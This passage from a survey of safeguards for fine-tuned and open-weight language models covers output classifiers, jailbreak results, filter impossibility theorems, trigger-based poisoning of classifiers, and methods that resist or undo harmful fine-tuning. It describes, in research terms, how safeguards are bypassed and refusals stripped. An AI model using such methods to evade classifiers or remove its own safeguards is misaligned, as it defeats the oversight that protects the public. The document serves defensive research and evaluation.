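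Kalai and colleagues also prove that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per answer. If the allowed ratio R is 32, this is about five bits. An attacker who collected 1,000 answers could get about 5,000 bits, or 630 characters of ordinary text. A provider could reduce this by capping the number of prompts, but honest customers may send millions.

### Constitutional classifiers

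Most providers would rather block harmful answers than every answer to which the reference model assigns low probability, so they put classifiers around the model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example. The "constitution" is a written description of what the classifiers should and shouldn't allow, and a language model uses it to generate examples for training them. They are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

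The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, which read each answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic says participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a subject.

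Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the newer version. The old classifiers could miss a request that an attacker had scattered through a long prompt, or an answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. The new system therefore judges the prompt and answer together. It works in two stages:

- A linear probe checks every exchange while the model writes. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, so it costs almost nothing to run.
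- If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores and decides whether to stop the answer.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The table compares the system with earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

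| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system clearly costs less, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Nobody in this programme found a universal jailbreak for either the newest system or the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme did find some for the two-classifier system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

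The refusal rate depends on where the provider sets the threshold. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger than for earlier models. It also uses access controls, safety training and later monitoring.

### When the customer has changed the model

Cunningham and colleagues' testers could only send prompts. A hostile customer can also change the model that the classifiers monitor. The probe is particularly exposed because it reads that model's activations, and fine-tuning could change what they mean, by accident or on purpose. The provider could instead apply the probe to the unmodified model, run on the same text, but this requires running a second model. Both the unmodified model and the separate classifier may also be unable to decode a cipher that the fine-tuned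 model learned from the customer's file.

Mathematical bounds on guardrails have a related limitation. *C-SafeGen* adjusts how a model picks its tokens so that the estimated risk stays below a chosen level, but the guarantee covers only one model configuration. A provider would have to recalculate the guarantee for every fine-tuned model, using prompts representative of those the attacker will send.

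The likelihood-ratio bound can fill part of this gap. The same proof applies if H is now the set of harmful answers that the classifier would miss, provided the classifier reads only the text. If the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 100 times, and the classifier misses one in 1,000 of those answers, then with k = 5 the fine-tuned service can give a harmful answer that gets past the classifier at most 0.032% of the time. The bound still holds if the attacker uses an unfamiliar cipher, as long as the reference model wouldn't write in it. But adding the classifier doesn't reduce the usefulness lost to k, and the provider still doesn't know the reference model's failure rate on the attacker's prompts.

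### Can there always be a good enough filter?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working together. The attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle, inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it and so can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

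The other theorems cover different filters under different assumptions. "Efficient" here means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Situation | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks prompts | Any that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Filter checks prompts; attacker and model share a secret key | Any efficient filter | One-way functions exist |
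| Filter checks prompts; everyone knows the model's public key | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption exists |
| Filter checks answers | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Filter rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain edits | A watermark can survive those edits |

Cryptographers widely believe the first three assumptions. The theorem about answers also depends on an unusual kind of harm, constructed by Ball and colleagues, in which an answer is harmful because of a message locked inside it. Finding that message takes longer than any efficient filter can run.

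All five theorems establish that such models exist, but not that filters must fail for Claude or any other particular model. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct are contrived. The results also cover only filters without access to the model's internals. A fine-tuning provider has the weights, so it can use probes or compare probabilities, and the likelihood-ratio bound doesn't depend on recognising harm.

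Still, fine-tuning comes close to meeting the conditions of the shared-key theorem. An ordinary user cannot agree on a secret with the model in advance, but a customer can put one in the training file. The provider may find it there, and the customer would also have to teach the model to decrypt reliably, which is much harder than teaching it a simple substitution cipher. The theorem rules out a general proof that filters work for every possible model, so a provider needs evidence about the model it serves.

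### The filter can be poisoned too

A classifier is also a fine-tuned model, so its training data can be poisoned too. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied an insider at an AI company who can add examples to that data. A few dozen examples were enough to make a classifier fail to flag harmful requests that contained a secret trigger, and the number needed didn't grow with the size of the training set. The results were similar on one of Anthropic's internal datasets, although it took somewhat more examples to make the trigger fully reliable, and the researchers trained only one classifier for each number of poisoned examples.

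In that experiment, the poisoned classifiers did about as well as the clean one on a fixed set of attacks, so the company might have deployed them. Human testers who adapt their attacks could have noticed something the fixed set missed, but they would have had no obvious way to guess the trigger. Bowers and colleagues suggest restricting who can change the training data.

Certificates against partial poisoning suit a classifier trained by the provider much better than a model fine-tuned on a customer's file. The provider chooses the classifier's data, most of which is clean, and the classifier outputs a single label instead of a long text. In a vote among 101 small classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, 32 added examples couldn't reverse a result of 83 to 18, because each example could change at most one vote. But these classifiers might miss ordinary attacks more often than one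 trained on all the data, since each would learn from so little.

A provider should also be careful about training its filters on customers' conversations, because every customer would then become a contributor to the filter.

### Who controls the server?

The likelihood-ratio bound holds against contributors and customers, including customers who set the reward, because it doesn't depend on how the weights were produced. It needs a reference model and serving software that the attacker can't change. Consensus sampling protects against contributors if enough of the models were trained on clean data. Classifiers can reduce harm from any of these attackers, but their success rates were measured in attacks on models that no hostile customer had trained.

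These protections don't restrain someone who has the model's weights. The classifiers and the comparison with the reference model are separate programs, and anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave those programs out. This is also true if a provider lets customers download their fine-tuned models, or if somebody steals the weights. For an open model, any protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive whatever training the new owner does.

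## Can a model be hardened so that later harmful training fails?

Nobody has hardened a language model so that its refusals survive a determined attacker who has the weights. Several early attempts looked strong, but most of the protection disappeared when other researchers repeated the attacks with small changes. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's original training has held up better, but it protects against a narrower danger.

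The developer of an open model has to finish hardening it before release. A fine-tuning provider can also harden its model, and has to do so only once rather than for every job.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks turn out badly. TAR's objective is

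minimise over θ:  λ₁ × average over attacks A of L_TR(A(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

A(θ) is the set of weights that attack A produces from θ. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe, and L_retain is low if the model before the attack keeps its ordinary abilities. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Calculate L_TR on the copy, and the gradient of L_TR with respect to the copy's weights.
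3. Apply that gradient to the original weights, together with the gradient of L_retain, and discard the copy.

The last step is an approximation. An exact gradient would have to account for how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a large model.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried an L_TR that maximizes the attacker's loss, but the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then came back down. Training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and kept the attacker's loss high throughout.

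TAR was used mainly to suppress knowledge. The test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on expert subjects related to weapons, and random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this test.

| Subject | Unprotected | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Other knowledge, unprotected → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
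| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The averages cover 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, most of them 500 steps long. Four other methods all ended above 60% in biology. TAR was clearly the best of the five, but it lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by 7 to 13 points, and some LoRA attacks still worked.

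TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. A fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the unprotected model. TAR also lowered the model's score for ordinary conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Noise, flat losses and self-destruction

In the same year, Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal states look like random noise at every layer when it processes harmful questions and answers. If those states contain no information about the harmful material, later training should have little to build on. They reported that a RepNoise model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could defeat the method.

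Booster and Antibody instead try to make harmful examples teach the model very little. Let L_harm be the loss on a set of harmful answers. It starts high in a model that refuses, and the attacker's training lowers it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, measure how much an attacker could gain by moving the weights a distance of at most ρ:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − the lowest value of L_harm within distance ρ of θ

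For small ρ this is roughly ρ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖, so a model with a low L_sharp has small harmful gradients. Nguyen and colleagues look for weights that refuse well and also sit in such a flat region. Each training step moves the weights against

∇L_align + λ∇L_sharp

where L_align is the ordinary loss on refusals. If a step on L_align alone would flatten the harmful loss enough, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to make up the difference. With a constant λ, the update is the same as Booster's, though Booster's designers reached it by simulating a harmful step and penalising the resulting fall in L_harm. Antibody also gives less weight to harmful-looking examples during the provider's own training run, a precaution that a weight holder would simply leave out.

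Making harmful gradients small protects the model most when the fine-tuning file also contains plenty of harmless data, because the harmless gradients then dominate each step. It protects much less when every example is harmful, because AdamW rescales the gradients, so shrinking all of them by the same factor hardly changes the size of the step. The loss is also flat only near the released weights, and Nguyen and colleagues note that defences built in before fine-tuning may fail against long training runs or large learning rates.

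A more drastic idea is to make harmful training ruin the model. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023, for an older type of language model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a recent version called SEAM. It trains the model so that the gradient of the harmful loss, g_harm, points in the opposite direction from the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, g_good. If the attacker takes a small step of size η against g_harm, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

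−η × (g_harm · g_good)

When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, this equals +η‖g_harm‖‖g_good‖, so getting better at harm makes the model worse at everything else.

That calculation covers one small step from the released weights, and the gradients may not stay opposed after hundreds of steps. The destruction is not permanent either, because an attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the original file. Kuo and colleagues also got models protected by TAR and SEAM to answer harmful requests without fine-tuning them.

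### Rerunning the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the protected models released by the RepNoise and TAR teams. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were meant to stop, and started with tests almost identical to those the teams had used.

A retest of RepNoise used its designers' own code, data and settings but put the training examples in random order, whereas the original code had always used the same order. It ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat.

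They also repeated three of the original attacks on the biology version of TAR, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy near chance and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so there is no sign of misreporting. One run per attack was not enough, because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

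Results also depended on the training software. The attacks on both defences generally became more reliable when run with a widely used training program instead of the designers' own.

Qi and colleagues then examined why TAR had stopped some attacks. In those attacks, the gradients were enormous for the first few steps, which probably moved the weights too far for the model to recover. When the researchers kept those early steps stable, the attacker's loss fell smoothly and the biology knowledge came back. This is discouraging because Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss specifically to avoid protection that lasted only a few steps.

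An early version of the TAR model still had biology knowledge that it was supposed to have lost. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% with no further training. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning on data without harmful content also undid both TAR and RepNoise. Just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour in the RepNoise model, and the researchers undid TAR with biology text that its designers had wanted the model to remember.

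Averages had also made TAR look stronger. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported a mean over 28 biology attacks. Twenty of these used the same kind of training on the same dataset with different settings. A defence can do well on such an average and still fail against some of the attacks. In a later version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report on 26 biology attacks.

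Qi and colleagues suggest that designers limit their claims as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A model could have a similar rating, but the tester would have to search the permitted fine-tuning attacks thoroughly, which is a very large search.

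### Longer simulated attacks

TAR simulated attacks of only 64 steps, and a real attacker can easily train for thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes longer simulations affordable by reusing them. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model for harm for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

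α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe responses to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to refuse even with δ added to its weights, and the second keeps it refusing without δ. The main experiments used an α of 0.5 and repeated the cycle 15 times. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, slightly less than TAR took in the same comparison.

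The main test was full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table gives the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI requests after this fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary refusal training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used to build the defence | 58.6% | 63.9% | 93.5% | 26.5% |
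| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.6% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 71.1% | 67.9% | 92.8% | 57.3% |

Booster made almost no difference, and TAR did worse than no hardening at all. Both results come from PATCHER's own evaluation, and someone else might have got more out of these rival methods. PATCHER more than halved the rate of harmful output when the attacker's examples came from a collection the developer had used. It cut the rate by only about a fifth when they came from Toxic-DPO, which is a serious weakness because the attacker chooses the data. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

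Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave poor protection and 300 steps gave much better protection, but going beyond that brought diminishing returns. The paper supports simulating more steps with a mathematical bound on the error in the gradient that PATCHER trains on. The bound gets looser as the real attack gets longer, and it doesn't limit how harmful the attacked model can become.

The results are good for a small model under this attack, but they come from the defence's designers, as TAR's results did in 2024.

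### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for hardened and ordinary models. They tried nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. The attacks included harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and a method that disturbs the model's internal state without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for about 7,500 trials in all.

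The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original accuracy on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the selected model could be one that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. When they removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% under one attack.

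All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released, including one hardened with TAR. TAR gave the clearest improvement of the five, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the unprotected model's 0.88. But even before any attack, TAR had reduced the model's general accuracy from about 45% to 18%. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

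One method did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, while other methods did more damage to the remaining seven. A developer who tested only that method would therefore have underestimated the risk for a third of the models.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four of the defences, including Booster, changed the average score across the malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge without making them safe.

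Some of these defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under a full-strength attack, models with the tuned defences all had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. A fine-tuning provider could benefit somewhat from this kind of hardening, since it can limit the number of steps and most honest customers' files contain little harmful data. But it can't stop a hostile customer from sending a file with more than 2% harmful data.

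Independent tests have often contradicted the results that designers report for their defenses. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. Independent testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

TamperBench gives only a lower limit on the damage attackers can do, because a longer search or a tenth kind of attack might do more. This hardly matters for models that have already failed, but a model that passed could still be vulnerable. Most of the models tested were small, although early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93. The study also covers only defences that make a model refuse, so it doesn't test models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

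### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal how. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms. A document containing at least two of them goes to a classifier, which decides whether it is about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one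 on general tests.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of specialist text for about 10,000 steps, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The models remained substantially resistant throughout this training, which was more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

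This is the strongest result in the field, but the attack was still small. It used 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of the number the model saw in its original training, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 at $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, noting that WMDP and its accompanying text cost over $200,000 to make. But the specialist text is available to registered researchers, and nobody has measured how much an attacker would need to spend on more dangerous material.

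The models and tests were limited too. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the standard biology test, and always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore built stricter versions of the test, including one without the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They didn't train the models as chatbots, and they tested knowledge of one subject, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

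A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, and filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than separately, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who already has the right text needs the model less, though it might still help them understand the text or combine it with other sources.

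Filtering also doesn't protect a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model needs no rare knowledge to write an abusive message, and it can learn to comply from a few examples. When other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, the models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better, and some were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. The theorems on hardening show that, even for facts, removing information doesn't by itself prove how hard it will be to put back.

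### Judging the model at its worst

A developer that can't stop people from removing a model's safeguards can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading developers of open models were testing this thoroughly. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss the following month, after trying to make the model as harmful as possible.

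Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's reinforcement-learning system, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

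OpenAI compared the results with two standards. One was an absolute threshold from its Preparedness Framework, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that its o3 model fell below this threshold. The harmful version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3.

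OpenAI's other standard was a comparison with existing open models, since releasing gpt-oss would add little danger if they were equally capable. The harmful version was generally the best open model in biology, but often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

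OpenAI had also cut some biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much more thorough.

The procedure assesses the risk of misuse better than testing refusals on the released model does, because it measures what the model can still do once its refusals are gone. It also used an attacker with more skill and money than most real ones. If a well-funded team with the developer's own tools can't make the model very dangerous, a novice with a rented processor probably can't either.

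The experiments by Wallace and colleagues can only establish a lower limit on how harmful the model could become. The weights will remain available, and somebody with better data or a method invented later could use them to make a more harmful model. Most of the biology tests also used harmless substitutes for the real task, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the conclusion depends on how well those skills predict the ability to cause harm.

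The relative comparison is uncertain in the other direction, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training. It therefore probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison also covered only models available in August 2025. If each developer accepts a small step beyond the best existing open model, these steps can add up to a large increase in danger, even if no single release looks reckless.

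A developer can use this procedure to justify releasing a model that proves weak enough. If the harmful version crosses the danger threshold, the procedure offers no way to make the weights safe to publish, so the developer has to keep them private.

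## Do theorems rule out a guarantee against someone who holds the weights?

Someone who holds a model's weights can train them for as long as they like, on any data. If the released weights are a bad starting point, the attacker can replace them with random numbers and train a new model from scratch. So no defence built into the weights can stop an attacker with unlimited resources from producing a harmful model. A developer can at most make harmful training require a lot of resources. Theorems from 2026 show that certain ways of proving a minimum resource requirement don't work, but they don't rule out every such proof.

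### How high could the minimum be?

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the quantity that a proof would have to bound. For a released model g and a level of performance p on the attacker's task,

C(g → p) = the cost of the cheapest attack that reaches p

A defence has a locking factor of κ if attacking the model takes at least κ times as much effort as attacking the same model without the defence. The attacker knows how the defence works, and the effort includes any trial and error over training settings.

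An attacker can always train a comparable model from scratch, or train one to imitate the released model's outputs at roughly the same cost. These two attacks limit how large κ can be. If stripping the safeguards from an undefended model costs $10 and training a comparable model costs $10 million, no defence can have a κ above a million. A guarantee with a κ far below that limit could still be useful.

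But the attack may only have to happen once, because one person can unlock a model and publish it for others to download. So the minimum cost of an attack has to be high enough to deter the best-funded person who might publish an unlocked copy, which is much harder than deterring a typical misuser.

Proving a minimum cost for attacks is also much harder than proving a maximum. Carrying out one attack for $100 shows that $100 is enough, but proving that every attack costs at least $100 requires accounting for attacks that nobody has invented. Cryptographers have the same problem, and nearly all practical encryption rests on unproven assumptions.

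### Curvature and the learning rate

Most attempts at a proof have aimed to bound the number of training steps. They start from the fact that a steep, sharply curved loss forces the attacker to train slowly.

Suppose the loss depends on two weights, a and b:

½(s × a² + L × b²)

A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ηs and b by 1 − ηL. If η is above 2/L, b grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges, so the more sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for both weights. With η = 1/L, each step shrinks a's distance from the minimum by only a fraction s/L. If s is 1, halving that distance takes seven steps when L is 10 and about 6,900 when L is 10,000.

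Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply this idea to open models. They use a standard result for any loss whose curvature never exceeds L. Let θ₀ be the released weights and θ* a point where training would settle. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches a gradient of length ε or less within k steps if

k ≥ L² × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

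For convex losses, a faster method, Nesterov acceleration, gets the loss to within ε of its minimum after k steps if k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1. Multiplying the curvature L by a million multiplies the earlier step count by a trillion and this one by about a thousand.

But these are numbers of steps that are enough. They don't show that the attacker needs that many, and an attack could succeed much sooner. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection to an earlier defence, whose supporting theorem was also an upper bound. It then derives a bound in the direction a defender needs. If R is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and the learning rate is very small, then after t steps

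remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/R)ᵗ × starting loss − G

where both losses are measured above the minimum. G grows with the learning rate and with the gradients the attacker meets on the way.

The developer can't calculate G before release, because it depends on the attacker's path. The proof also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of real language models, and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at each step, which an attacker doesn't have to do. The formula therefore can't certify that a model is safe, but it is useful for designing a defence, because it shows that keeping harmful gradients small matters as well as making the curvature uneven.

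BECON, the defence built on this analysis, does slow harmful training. A Llama-2-7B model protected with BECON and trained only on harmful examples had a harmfulness rate of 1% after five epochs, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. A fivefold increase in the learning rate raised the five-epoch figure to 34%. Models protected with TAR or RepNoise reached about 55% after 50 epochs, so BECON's advantage had nearly disappeared by then.

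### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

Rosati and colleagues designed a defence called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, that raises the curvature as far as the developer likes.

Suppose a model multiplies an input by a weight w of about 1. The developer replaces this with two multiplications, first by αw and then by 1/α, which leaves the output unchanged. But training adjusts the two weights separately, and a change to the second now has α times as much effect on the output. With a squared-error loss, the curvature for that weight rises by a factor of about α². If α is 10,000, the largest stable learning rate falls by a factor of about 100 million. The rest of the model still needs an ordinary learning rate, so it hardly learns anything at the smaller one.

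SpecDef does this to whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. In the main experiments, SpecDef multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by α, and added layers that exactly cancelled the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that the loss's largest curvature is at least a constant times the enlarged singular value. The constant can be very small if neighbouring matrices are poorly aligned, which is one reason to change several directions and layers. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss takes less than 15 seconds.

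SpecDef worked well against ordinary training. The researchers took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to forget dangerous biology, a process called unlearning, and tried to train the knowledge back in. Without SpecDef, the model got back to 60% on the WMDP biology questions within about 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, training diverged in all 15 runs, across five learning rates, and the model did no better than guessing. Each of ten earlier defences failed at one or more learning rates. TAR, for example, lasted 510 steps at the lowest rate but only about 66 at a higher one.

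Protecting refusals required a larger α. At α = 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, some harmful fine-tuning runs still succeeded, in far fewer steps than the 293 the unmodified model needed. Rosati and colleagues explain that SpecDef also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training if it doesn't diverge. So a developer who picks too small an α can make an attack easier. At α = 1,000,000, every run diverged and harmfulness stayed below 5%.

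Optimisers that estimate and adjust for curvature didn't get around the defence either. The most successful, Muon, diverged in every run once α reached 100,000. The model's scores on general tests moved by no more than about one percentage point, even with an α of a billion.

SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too. That may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants to stop people from removing safeguards by accident.

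### The price of undoing it

Everything changes when the attacker knows about the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove two theorems about this case.

The first result is that a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit, while keeping the outputs the same, has to do it by changing the weight matrices. This holds for networks that alternate weight matrices with simple nonlinear functions, assuming that the training data is bounded, that these functions don't stretch their inputs much, and that their first two derivatives are similarly limited. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to transformers, the networks behind modern language models, under some further technical assumptions.

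The second theorem limits what it costs to reverse such a change. Let n be the number of layers and M the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce

M to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers

The model becomes about k times as large and still gives the same answers.

The developer gains little by strengthening the distortion. To reduce a singular value of a million to 10, the attacker needs k = 6. If the developer raises the value to a billion, the attacker needs k = 9, so making the distortion a thousand times stronger only forces the attacker to make the model 50% larger.

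The theorem is about singular values, so Rosati and colleagues ran experiments to check that fast training also returned. They distorted one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many extra layers an attacker needed to retrain it. The attacker needed one extra layer at α = 100,000, two at α = 1 million and three at α = 1 billion.

Undoing the defence takes more memory and time when the developer has changed every layer. With a small model, SmolLM2-360M, the attacker needed a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, six times when α was a million and ten times when α was ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That still fits on a good gaming card.

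The theorem gives an upper bound on the resources an attacker needs, and attacks that need fewer may exist. Rosati and colleagues think a general attack that needs fewer is unlikely, though they haven't proved this. They also accept that an attacker who recognises SpecDef's added layers can reverse the basic version more simply.

The theorems rule out defences that keep the model's outputs the same and slow training by raising the curvature. Rosati and colleagues go further and apply the conclusion to any method that tries to maximise harmful training time. The only other options they see are to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum or to start far from any harmful set of weights. Bad minima seem to be rare and hard to find on purpose, and a little random noise can get training out of them. Fine-tuning also rarely has to move the weights far. These are good reasons to doubt that either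 option would work, but they are not part of the proof.

### Making training cost more than running

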